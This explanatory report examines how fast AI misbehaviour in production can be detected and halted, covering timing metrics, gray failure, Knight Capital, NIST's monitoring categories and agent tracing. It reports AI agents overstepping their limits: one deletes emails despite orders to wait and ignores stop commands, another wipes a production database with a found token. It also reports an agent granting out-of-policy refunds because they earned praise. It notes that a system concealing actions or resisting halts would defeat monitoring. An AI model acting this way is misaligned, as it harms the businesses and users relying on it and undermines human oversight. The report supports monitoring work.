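# Detecting AI misbehaviour in production fast enough for a halt to matter

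## What it means to watch an AI system in use

Monitoring an AI system in use means measuring what it does while people rely on it for real work, so that someone can notice when it goes wrong and stop it. Most of the tools come from software operations, where engineers have long watched servers and networks for faults. They work well for detecting a machine that has broken, but much less well when the machine runs without faults and produces wrong output.

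IBM found a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds outside policy after such refunds had brought it good reviews, according to *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a March 2026 Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV that relays CNBC. These refunds need not cause a software error, and the customers had no reason to complain. Refund software normally checks that the order and the account exist, but unless someone has also built the refund policy into it, a wrong refund returns the same success code as a right one.

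An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The model provider is the company that trains and serves the model. The deployer is the organisation that builds the model into an application and runs that application for users. Production is live use on real tasks, including a company's internal use, as opposed to testing. Each run of an agent can leave a trace, which is the ordered record of inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and times.

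Misbehaviour is any output or action that breaks the system's specification, its instructions or the limits of its task, whatever the cause. Many causes are mundane, such as a mistake in the instructions. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* recounts how an employee of a large US retailer made such a mistake with an email bot, which then sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The story is second-hand, as a vice president at a company that sells employee-monitoring software told it to Bloomberg without naming the retailer. The bot may have followed its faulty instructions exactly, but it still misbehaved, because sending false cancellations would break any retailer's specification.

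A halt is any step that stops the misbehaviour: rolling back a model, disabling a tool, revoking credentials, ending a run or shutting the system down. Halts can be small; for example, a deployer could take the refund tool away from a customer-service agent and leave it answering questions about opening hours.

### From onset to the end of harm

Seven moments separate the first wrong action from its last consequence. The times below belong to an invented refund agent.

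| Moment | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The misbehaviour begins | Monday 09:00: the agent approves its first refund outside policy |
| First signal | Evidence of it exists somewhere | Monday 09:00: the trace holds the refund and the order details |
| Alert | A notification goes out | Tuesday 14:00: a rule on refund totals opens a ticket |
| Recognition | A person or rule able to trigger a halt identifies the misbehaviour | Wednesday 10:00: an engineer picks up the ticket and reads the traces |
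| Decision | Someone chooses to stop it | Wednesday 10:40: a manager agrees to withdraw the tool |
| Halt | The stop takes effect | Wednesday 11:00: the refund tool rejects the agent's calls |
| End of harm | The last consequence is over | Three weeks later: the firm settles the last disputed account |

Time to detection is the time from onset to recognition, which was 49 hours in this case. Response time is the time from recognition until the halt takes effect, which was one hour. The evidence was on disk for nearly all of the 49 hours, but the rule didn't fire until hour 29, and nobody read the ticket for another 20 hours.

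In real incidents, some of these moments happen together and others don't happen. If a rule automatically disables the tool, alert, recognition and decision coincide. If a customer telephones, recognition can come without an alert. An alert, in the usual sense, does not count as recognition until someone has opened it. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's book on running large software services, defines an alert as a notification intended for a human to read, which a system pushes to a ticket queue, an email address or a pager.

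Software operations has its own timing metrics for incidents, which start and stop at different points. In Blameless' *Definitions for common SRE terminology*, a software vendor's glossary, "mean time to detect" is the average interval from the start of an issue to the alert. For the invented agent that gives 29 hours, because the ticket's wait in the queue isn't counted. The same glossary starts "mean time to repair" when someone acknowledges the incident, which gives one hour. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* measures time to recovery from the start of customer impact to its mitigation, which includes detection and gives 50 hours. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* adds the times taken to detect the problem, engage the right engineer and fix it, and calls the sum time to mitigate, which comes to a similar total. MTTR can stand for either repair or recovery, so the same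 incident can have an MTTR of one hour or 50.

GitLab also sets a target of detecting more than 80% of its severe incidents itself. This is useful to record alongside response times, since a company can report a short recovery time and still depend on its customers to tell it that something is wrong.

Averages of these times can mislead. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulation and statistical analysis to show that mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation are poorly suited to making decisions or analysing trends. The trade article *5 mean time reliability metrics to follow* adds that a team may have to guess when an incident began. Guessing can be harder for an AI system than for a server that crashed at a specific time, because a model that was wrong in 2% of its answers last month and is wrong in 4% now may have no single moment of onset.

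One of the later gaps in the chain, between the decision to halt and the halt itself, is easy to overlook. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an employee of the agent vendor Kore.ai, retells what happened when Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox and told it to do nothing until she approved. The agent deleted and archived over 200 emails while she typed stop commands on her phone. She had already decided to stop it, but it halted only when she ran to her computer and killed the process.

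The other gap is between the halt and the end of the harm. Entrepreneur's article also describes a consumer electronics company whose AI priced a flagship device at an 85% discount for three hours. More than 700 customers ordered it, and customer service spent weeks dealing with the fallout. A halt could not recall orders already placed, so it had to come early to limit the harm.

### Why ordinary checks miss failures of meaning

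If a team can measure only four things about a service, Google recommends latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand arrives), errors (the rate of failed requests) and saturation (how full the service is). Many teams add uptime, the share of time for which the service answers at all. All of these could look excellent for the refund agent even if its replies were wrong, because they measure whether a reply arrived, how fast and at what load, but not its content. Success codes for tool calls have the same limitation. A database that deletes a table on request returns the same code whether or not the task called for the deletion.

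Google's definition of an error includes a reply that carries HTTP code 200, the web's standard mark of success, but has the wrong content. According to the chapter, only end-to-end tests can detect such errors. An end-to-end test sends a request as a user would and compares the reply with one known to be right. This works for a shop's checkout page but poorly for a language model, because users may ask anything, the same question can draw different answers, and nobody has the correct answer to most live requests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of good reference answers among the main barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works. Where such answers exist, they are often late or expensive. Fixed test questions still help, but they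 cover only the cases that someone thought of.

### Gray failure

Engineers of large cloud services met a version of this problem before language models were widely used. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to describe failures that disrupt an application while the failure detector reports that the system is healthy. In the paper's model, a *system* provides a service and an *app* uses it. Inside the system, an *observer* gathers information about the system's health and a *reactor* acts on that information, for example by restarting a machine. Gray failure occurs when at least one app registers the system as unhealthy but the observer registers it as healthy, so the reactor does nothing.

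The simplest example involves heartbeats, the regular messages a program sends to show that it is running. If the part of the program that answers requests gets stuck but the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the detector reports the program as healthy. At Azure, faults such as a driver bug cut some virtual machines off from the network. Their heartbeats still reached the detector because they went through a helper program on the same physical host, bypassing the broken network. Recovery did not begin until a user reported the problem.

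A late halt can also make a failure worse if it responds to a symptom rather than the cause. In another Azure incident, a reporting bug hid that a storage server was almost full, so the storage manager kept sending it data. The server crashed and rebooted several times until a detector detected the reboots and took it out of service. This shifted load onto the remaining servers, more of them degraded in the same way, and the failure cascaded.

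Huang and colleagues describe how gray failure typically progresses. The system first suppresses minor faults, then enters a gray phase that users notice but the detector misses, and finally fails completely, which the detector does register. They judge from experience, not a published count, that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. Li and Huang (2024) presented further case studies from Azure in a conference talk, *Gray Failure*. The 2017 paper proposes monitoring several health indicators instead of a single heartbeat, sending probes that imitate what apps do, and combining observations from many machines. None of these fully closes the gap between what the detector registers and what users experience, since a cloud operator cannot track how every customer uses the service.

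*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent system that Wu runs, which has about 40 scheduled jobs. During each failure, the automated indicators showed no problem for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, and detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair.

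One of the incidents began with a malformed character in some scraped text. The character made a request fail, and a logging mistake stored the error messages with the material for a nightly summary. The language model that wrote the summary then produced a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the user received it as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent, false output.

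These figures come from one system, whose operator classified the incidents with help from the AI assistant that had helped build it. Wu selected incidents that were silent, and acknowledges that this largely explains why unit tests caught almost none of them. The figures also leave out any failure that nobody has found yet. The 60-day case involved no model output; the operating system had blocked a backup job from accessing a disk. The study shows that a heavily tested agent system can fail for days with every indicator green, but a single case gives little guidance on how often this happens elsewhere.

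Fail-plausible output also fits poorly with the original definition of gray failure, which assumes that someone is harmed and can tell. A user who believes a false digest has noticed nothing, and if the detector also reports nothing, Huang and colleagues' scheme counts no failure. The refund agent is a worse case, because the people best placed to observe it were rewarding it. Closing the gap between what the detector reports and what users notice would not have helped the company that paid. Catching such a failure requires a person or program to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

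### The six categories of NIST AI 800-4

Rao and colleagues at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, published their report, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. They began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. (The report gives a total of over 250 participants, which is more than these figures add up to.) The review meanwhile grew to 87 papers, two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the whole process produced six categories.

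| Category | NIST's question | Bearing on time to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Central: wrong answers, gradual decline, actions outside the task |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Supplies the ordinary checks and much of the logging |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Relevant where users notice and report faults |
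| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Central: attacks, misuse, attempts to evade a monitor |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Relevant where a rule forbids a particular action |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Slight: the effects are slow and spread over many people |

The right-hand column is a judgement about halts, not part of NIST's scheme. Functionality and security matter most because they cover misbehaviour that an operator could stop within hours or minutes. The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a refund outside policy is a failure of function, and also of compliance if the policy implements a consumer law.

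The report collects the difficulties that practitioners describe but does not measure how well anyone's monitoring works. The workshops were not recorded, so the quotations are near-verbatim notes, and the literature search stopped in June 2025. The report calls best practices, validated methodologies and common terminology "nascent". NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the document, describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space". Loose terminology is an older complaint. Google notes that ordinary software monitoring has no uniformly shared vocabulary either, even inside the company.

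The report raises questions about speed but sets no targets. Attendees asked how often monitoring should happen, and one wondered, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and a further question was who could act on a finding at all.

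## Why time to detection limits what a halt is worth

A halt cannot undo harm that has already happened, and nobody halts a system that seems to be working. So a halt can prevent at most the harm still to come when someone notices the problem. Earlier detection raises that limit, but a faster off switch does not.

### A formula for the value of a halt

Suppose an AI system starts to misbehave at time zero, and let h(t) stand for the harm it does per hour, t hours later, if nobody intervenes. Each harm counts at the moment it becomes unavoidable. A sale at the wrong price, for example, counts when the customer places a binding order, even if the firm loses the money weeks later. Let D be the time to detection, R the response time and T the time at which the misbehaviour would have ended by itself, perhaps because the job was finished. The halt takes effect at D + R, so the harm it prevents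 is

V = ∫ h(t) dt, from t = D + R to t = T.

Since R cannot be negative, V never exceeds the integral from D to T, which is the value of a halt that works the instant somebody recognises the problem. If the misbehaviour ends before the halt takes effect, V is zero. V is also zero if the misbehaviour is never detected, however good the switch is. An operator that detects half of its incidents therefore gets, on average, half as much value per incident as it gets from a detected one, assuming that the incidents it misses are otherwise like those it catches.

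The formula depends only on the sum of D and R, so saving an hour on either has the same benefit. Detection limits the value of a halt more than response does only where it takes longer, as it did in Wu's assistant system. Detection probably often takes longer, because a team can rehearse a response until it takes minutes but can't rehearse noticing a fault it hasn't thought of. With Summer Yue's emails, though, the harmful delay came after detection.

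V also doesn't subtract the value of the useful work that a halt interrupts. An operator who isn't sure that anything is wrong has to weigh that loss against the chance that the alert is right.

### Three ways for harm to build up

How much harm late detection allows depends on the shape of h(t). The table compares three invented incidents, each of which would do $720,000 of harm over 72 hours. In the first, the harm runs at a constant $10,000 an hour. In the second, an agent deletes a database in the second minute of its run and does nothing else wrong. In the third, the harm rate doubles every six hours.

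| Halt takes effect at | Saved, constant harm | Saved, front-loaded harm | Saved, growing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 24 | $480,000 | $0 | about $717,400 |
| Hour 48 | $240,000 | $0 | about $675,200 |
| Hour 48 and five minutes | $239,167 | $0 | about $674,700 |
| Hour 60 | $120,000 | $0 | about $540,100 |

If an AI causes harm at a constant $10,000 an hour and is detected at hour 48, halting it instantly instead of in five minutes prevents $833 of harm, while detecting it at hour 24 prevents $240,000.

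Reliability engineers already use the constant case to rank risks. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, a post on Google's cloud blog, estimates the yearly loss from each kind of failure as

(time to detect + time to repair) × failures per year × share of users affected.

Brown's time to detect runs until the issue reaches "someone (or something) capable of remediating it", so it includes the time an alert waits in a queue. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) describes a typical risk in which a new release breaks a small set of requests, nobody notices for a day, and a rollback then fixes it quickly. Suppose this happens four times a year, the rollback takes ten minutes and 5% of users are affected. Brown's formula gives (1,440 + 10) × 4 × 0.05 = 290 minutes of lost service a year. Halving the detection time would save 144 of those minutes, compared with one minute from halving the rollback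 time.

A service that promises 99.9% availability can lose about 526 minutes a year, and Brown considers any single risk unacceptable if it uses more than a quarter of that allowance. Even an instant rollback would leave the risk of a bad release above this limit. To bring it below, the team would have to detect the bad release in under 11 hours. These figures are rough. Brown warns that the inputs are often intuition and asks only that they be right to within an order of magnitude.

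Sachto also counts some less obvious delays. If a logging system takes five minutes to ingest data, every alert that relies on it comes five minutes later. Noisy alerting can add more time, 30 minutes in Sachto's example. An automated response is faster but still not instant, since even an automatic switch to another region takes time to work.

A front-loaded incident is different because the agent does nothing wrong until the harmful action itself, so there is nothing to detect earlier and only a check before the action can prevent it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports such a case at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder said that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, with one call to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

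Whether harm counts as front-loaded depends partly on the speed of the detector. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly wiped a developer's files. A person would react too slowly to prevent most of that loss, so for them the harm is front-loaded. For a rule that counts deletions and cuts off access within ten seconds, the harm is closer to constant. If the files disappeared at a steady pace, such a rule would have saved about nine-tenths of them.

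Late detection matters less when the rate of harm grows over time. In the third incident the rate has doubled eight times by hour 48 and would have doubled twelve times by hour 72, so the share of harm already done is (2⁸ − 1)/(2¹² − 1), or about 6%. A halt at that point still prevents the other 94%. The share then rises quickly, reaching half by hour 66.

The 94% assumes that the halt still works at hour 48. Harm often grows because the problem spreads, and switching off the original source may not affect the copies. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on protecting stored data, describes how bad data spreads as other records copy it or point to it, and how each later update makes a restore harder. After an operator stops the agent that wrote the bad data, other programs still read and copy it, so some harm continues after D + R and the formula overstates V.

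### What an operator can still undo

A halt does not reverse earlier harm, but an operator can follow it with a restore. Suppose the operator can undo any harmful action for W hours after it happens. A halt at D + R followed immediately by an undo then prevents or reverses all harm from D + R − W onwards, as if the halt had come W hours earlier. In the constant-harm incident, a 24-hour window would double the value of detection at hour 48, to $480,000. With a 48-hour window, anyone who notices the database deletion within two days can restore all the data.

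PocketOS would have had such a window if the agent had deleted its data through Railway's dashboard. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, deletions from the dashboard took effect after 48 hours, but deletions through its API, the interface for programs, ran at once. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used the API. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost data through the same API call. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

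Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the delay to the API, but this could not undo the disruption the outage had caused. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. During that time, according to the founder, some rental firms could not find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars.

Backups restore an earlier state rather than undo a single action, so a useful copy must predate the problem. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. If an agent began corrupting records ten days ago, every daily copy contains some of the damage. The newest clean weekly copy may be up to a week older than the first corrupted record, and restoring it would also remove the good records written since, unless someone merges them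 back in. Once 89 days have passed since the corruption began, no clean copy remains. The page also warns that wiping a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, deletes all its backups.

Slow corruption can go undetected for longer than such windows last. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks to months after releasing the faulty code. Google therefore commonly sets undo windows of 15 to 60 days before final deletion. According to the chapter, there is little reason for longer windows because most problems come to light within 60 days. Longer windows also use more storage and can conflict with a promise to erase users' data. Google also shortens D by running programs that check Gmail's stored data for inconsistencies, mostly every day. These checks use a significant portion of the service's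 computing resources. Extra live copies are no substitute because they reproduce mistaken deletions too.

Some actions cannot be undone however quickly they are detected, such as sending an email that the recipient has read or making a trade that another firm has accepted.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unwanted trades. No AI model was involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, traces the loss to a software update. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

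Knight's order router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, it sent smaller orders for each one without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

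The first signal came at 8:01, when an internal system sent a group of staff the first of 97 emails about the router with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes in which reading the emails might have let them prevent the entire loss.

Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts, lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began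 to run Power Peg as well.

The SEC does not say when anyone understood that the router was at fault, so the 45 minutes can't be split cleanly into detection and response. Each minute cost Knight about $10 million on average. Sachto recommends rolling back a new release because this usually helps users sooner than writing a patch, but a rollback helps only if the old version works. Staff could have disconnected the router without a diagnosis, knowing only that it was sending unwanted orders, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

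### Stops that need no detection

Some halts take effect whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so the second premise, that a halt needs a reason, is not always true. These halts matter most when misbehaviour is never detected.

An approval step requires a person or program to agree to an action before it happens, so it can prevent a sudden deletion that a halt would come too late to stop. The agent in Railway's dashboard, for instance, places destructive operations in a list of pending changes for the user to review. Approval takes time and attention for every action that needs it, including the harmless ones. The approver also has to recognise a bad action, so the difficulty of detection moves earlier but remains. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation at Knight could have revealed the missed server.

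A cap works by counting, so it can limit harm before anyone recognizes the misbehaviour. A cap on total spending limits the integral of h(t), and a cap on the rate of spending limits h(t) itself. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, so at that average pace a working limit would have stopped it in about a second. Knight had automatic shutdowns based on losses, but only for some strategies of one trading group.

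A cap also blocks legitimate bursts of activity, and it misses anything that stays below it. Another control at Knight limited order prices to within 9.5% of the market price. It did not stop repeated orders at ordinary prices, and it did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Similarly, a refund agent limited to $50 per refund could keep issuing $49 refunds indefinitely.

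Expiring permissions shorten T. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, issues certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*, Aas (2025) said it would offer six-day certificates alongside the usual 90-day ones. A thief who steals a certificate's private key can impersonate the site. The owner is supposed to revoke the certificate, but Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* says revocation "doesn't work very well", and a compromised certificate may stay in use until it expires. A short lifetime therefore limits the damage even if nobody detects the theft, or if the halt, in this case revocation, fails.

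Short-lived certificates must be renewed more often. *Short-Lived Certificates Coming to Let's Encrypt* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes an announcement in which the organisation considers that it may need to issue 20 times as many certificates. Websites practically need software that renews them automatically. Expiry stops a thief who holds an old key, but an AI agent whose access renews automatically can keep misbehaving under each new permission. For expiry to stop that agent, someone has to decide each time whether to renew, which brings back the burden of approval.

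Scheduled stops also shorten T by ending a run at a fixed time, whatever it is doing. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk left test data in use after a weekend exercise, quoted prices from it on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded in part with a scheduled stop, restricting that system to market hours. Such a stop causes little disruption if nobody needs the system overnight, but much more if it interrupts a long task. It also doesn't limit harm that occurs entirely within the permitted hours, as all 45 minutes of the 2012 failure did. A staged release, which gives a new version to a few users first, reduces h(t) instead by limiting how many people a fault can affect.

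These stops narrow the second premise. An operator can limit harm without detecting anything, but only by slowing, capping or interrupting good work along with bad. Stopping only the misbehaviour requires a way to tell the two apart.

### Catastrophe and hostile intent are not premises

Both premises hold whether the harm comes from a misplaced file or a hostile machine: a stop cannot undo the past, and people and rules trigger one only for a reason. The harm in h(t) can be any of the ordinary consequences of a service failure listed in Google's *Embracing Risk*, such as lost revenue or users' loss of trust. A system that tried to conceal its actions would probably lengthen D, and one that resisted a halt would lengthen R, but V would still be at most the integral of h(t) from D to T.

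The SEC argued for the ability to halt on such grounds. It faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally, and said technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The "potentially catastrophic consequences" mentioned in the order are consequences for the firm, its customers and the market. The rule Knight broke dates from 2010 and requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders beyond pre-set credit or capital limits. It applies whether the cause is a bad algorithm or a technician who missed a server.

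Abdelwahab similarly argues that destructive actions by AI agents should be slow and reversible, because an agent works from its own interpretation of a task, which can drift. Railway has an interest in this argument, since the post explains the company's own failure and promotes its products. The post's claim that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool. The case for a 48-hour delay on deletions doesn't depend on that claim.

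The SEC wanted brokers to be able to disconnect a router, Sachto wants teams to roll back a release, and Abdelwahab wants users to be able to cancel a deletion. None of them asks for a switch that turns off a whole AI system. Ordinary losses are enough to justify the narrower stops, but justifying a switch for the whole system also requires showing that narrower stops would be too slow or would miss part of the problem.

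## What is recorded, and who can see it

Stopping the bad refunds without blocking the good ones requires a record that distinguishes them. For an agent, that record is the trace. Its contents depend on settings the deployer chooses, and some of the relevant evidence never reaches the deployer.

### One request through its trace

A trace consists of spans. Each span records when one step of a run started and ended, which step called it, and a list of labelled values called attributes. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data that programs emit about their own operation, publishes naming conventions for AI spans so that different tools can read the same record.

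Suppose a customer asks the invented refund agent for money back on headphones that arrived late. The agent searches the refund policy, looks up the order, issues a refund and replies. The table traces this run using two OpenTelemetry pages, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.

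| Span | Step | Normally recorded, where available | Recorded only if the deployer opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The whole run | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Agent's instructions; chat history |
| `chat` | The model asks for the policy | Model requested, model that answered, response identifier, token counts, reason for stopping | Full prompt and output |
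| `retrieval` | A search finds the policy | Identifier of the document store | Search text; identifiers and scores of the documents found |
| `execute_tool` | A tool fetches the order | Tool's name, call identifier, any error | Order number; order details |
| `execute_tool` | A tool issues the refund | Tool's name, call identifier, any error | Amount; result |
| `chat` | The model writes the reply | As for the first `chat` span | Full prompt and output |

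A real trace would hold more `chat` spans, since the agent usually calls the model again after each tool returns. The requested and responding model names can differ. In OpenTelemetry's example, a program requests `gpt-4` and gets an answer from `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version.

With the normal settings, this trace shows that the refund tool ran and returned no error, but not how much it paid or for which order. In the timeline for the invented agent, the trace held these details from the first bad refund, which is possible only if the deployer had turned on content capture. Otherwise someone would have to find the amount in the payment system and match it to the run.

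OpenTelemetry doesn't record prompts and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. For busy production systems, it recommends storing them elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. The deployer can then let engineers see timings but not customers' messages.

The defaults suit questions about speed and cost. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, and asks whether the model, a slow tool or a series of retries caused the delay. An engineer can answer that from span times and token counts, without the text of the conversation.

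Even full content capture leaves gaps. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that spans appear only if the software emits them and do not expose a model's private reasoning. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tool calls that automatic recording misses. If an agent writes a script and runs it in a shell, the trace may hold one tool span while the script changes hundreds of files. Any record of those changes would be in the operating system's logs.

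The conventions are unfinished. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 replaced the attribute that named the AI system, 1.40 added retrieval spans and 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. The old web page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only redirects readers there. Wang, whose employer sells software that exports such traces, found that the new repository had no official release by 21 August 2026 and still labelled the conventions "Development".

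Renaming an attribute can disable a monitor without causing an error. An alert rule that searches for the old name stops matching after an upgrade, and the lack of alerts looks like good behaviour. OpenTelemetry (2026) similarly warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. To avoid sudden breaks, OpenTelemetry says older recording software should keep its existing names unless the user opts in to new ones. The drawback is that two parts of the same agent may label the same thing differently.

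### What observability tools add

Observability tools collect spans, store them and display each run as a tree that engineers can search. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a security guide, lists Langfuse, Arize and Datadog among the off-the-shelf products. Langfuse stores scores and media files alongside traces, and lets a team copy a trace into a dataset for later tests. LangChain's LangSmith stores traces with users' feedback. Deployers can run Arize Phoenix and MLflow on their own servers. Datadog sells general monitoring, so its customers can view AI spans beside data from servers and databases.

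These products make evidence easier to find, but somebody still has to define what counts as wrong. OpenTelemetry has a standard event for recording an evaluator's score, as Wang notes, but it does not evaluate anything itself. The scores can come from anomaly detectors or from judge models, which are language models that grade other models' work.

Traces can help engineers find the cause of a problem once someone suspects one. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) retells Anthropic's account of Claude Research, a system in which a lead agent delegates searches to several others. Users reported that it missed readily available information. The team could not tell whether the agents wrote poor queries, chose poor sources or ran into tool failures until it added tracing to the production system. Because users had already detected the failure, tracing shortened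 the response more than the detection.

### Sampling, retention, redaction and delay

Storing every trace can be expensive, so some teams keep only a sample. Langfuse's libraries include a setting for the sampling rate. At a rate of 10%, there is a 90% chance that a single bad run will not be recorded. If the refund agent approves one bad refund an hour, the first to be recorded comes, on average, nine hours after the first it approved.

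If a program chooses which runs to sample as they start, the choice can't depend on how they end. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available for that choice, including the operation, the provider and the requested model, but not the size of a refund. A team can instead select traces with errors or large payments, but it then has to hold each trace until the run finishes. OpenTelemetry also states that software that uploads prompts and outputs to external storage should do so whether or not the sampler keeps the span.

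Retention settings limit how far back an investigation can go. According to Langfuse's *Data Retention*, the service deletes nothing automatically unless a project sets a retention period, which must be at least three days. If a project sets one, the service deletes expired traces every night, and nobody can recover them. Its cheapest cloud plan limits viewing to the last 30 days, although the older data still exists. With a 30-day retention period, a team that discovers a fault 45 days after it began has no traces from the first 15 days, so it can't tell when the fault started or count the early victims. The slow data corruption at Google could easily have lasted longer than 30 days.

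LangSmith has a base retention period for traces and an extended one. LangChain says that feedback, for example, can upgrade a trace to the longer period. Traces without feedback can therefore expire sooner, and these are likely to include silent failures.

Langfuse's *Masking sensitive LLM data* describes functions that redact sensitive text before trace data leaves the application. Langfuse can also mask data on the server, but only for events that arrive through its OpenTelemetry endpoint, not the older one. Redaction can remove too much. If it removes order numbers, nobody can match a refund to its order. Replacing each number with the same code wherever it appears would preserve the match without showing the number.

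Finally, a trace takes time to become searchable. OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span when the step it records ends. In a six-hour run, spans for single model calls may arrive within seconds, but the span for the whole run arrives after six hours, and a rule that needs the complete trace cannot fire before then. The sending program also groups events into batches. One Langfuse library by default sends a batch every 10 seconds or whenever 15 events have queued up, according to Tessl, which hosts documentation for software libraries. The receiving server then needs time to process the events.

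A ten-second delay would hardly matter in the refund agent's case, where the misbehaviour lasted two days. PocketOS's data was deleted in nine seconds, so with the same defaults, the first evidence might have been sent only after the data was gone.

### What the provider sees and what the deployer sees

When a deployer rents a model from another company, evidence of any misbehaviour is split between the two companies. The table shows the usual split. A company that builds an application on its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude Research, can hold all the evidence itself.

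| | Model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Traffic from many customers; model and serving versions; sometimes reasoning hidden from customers | The task; the agent's permissions; what its tools changed; how each case ended |
| Can notice | A fault that follows a model update; the same attack on many customers; misuse by one account | A refund outside policy; an action outside the task; a rise in complaints or reversed transactions |
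| Tends to miss | A wrong action in a well-formed request | A problem that originates in the model or its serving software |
| Can halt by | Rolling back the model; blocking requests; suspending an account | Disabling a tool; revoking credentials; ending a run; switching models; shutting down the application |

The provider's halts are broad. Rolling back a model affects every customer who uses that version, and suspending an account stops a firm's agents that are working properly along with the one that is misbehaving. These halts can also be incomplete, because cutting an agent off from its model prevents its next decision but doesn't stop a script that is already running. The deployer can stop one tool in one application, but it usually can't restore an older hosted model unless the provider still offers it.

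A failure could also fall between the two. Suppose a provider updates the software that serves a model but keeps the model's name. After the update, the model more often fills in a missing currency field with US dollars. The refund agent handles some Canadian orders, and its refund tool accepts the field without an error. A customer who paid 90 Canadian dollars gets 90 US dollars back, roughly a third too much, and has little reason to object.

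A few days later, the deployer's finance team notices that refunds exceed sales on some Canadian orders. The model name, instructions and agent version in the traces are unchanged, so engineers spend a day searching their own code. Meanwhile, the provider can see that the currency field is now filled in more often across thousands of customers. Every request is valid, and the change could look like an improvement to the provider, which doesn't know the currency of any order.

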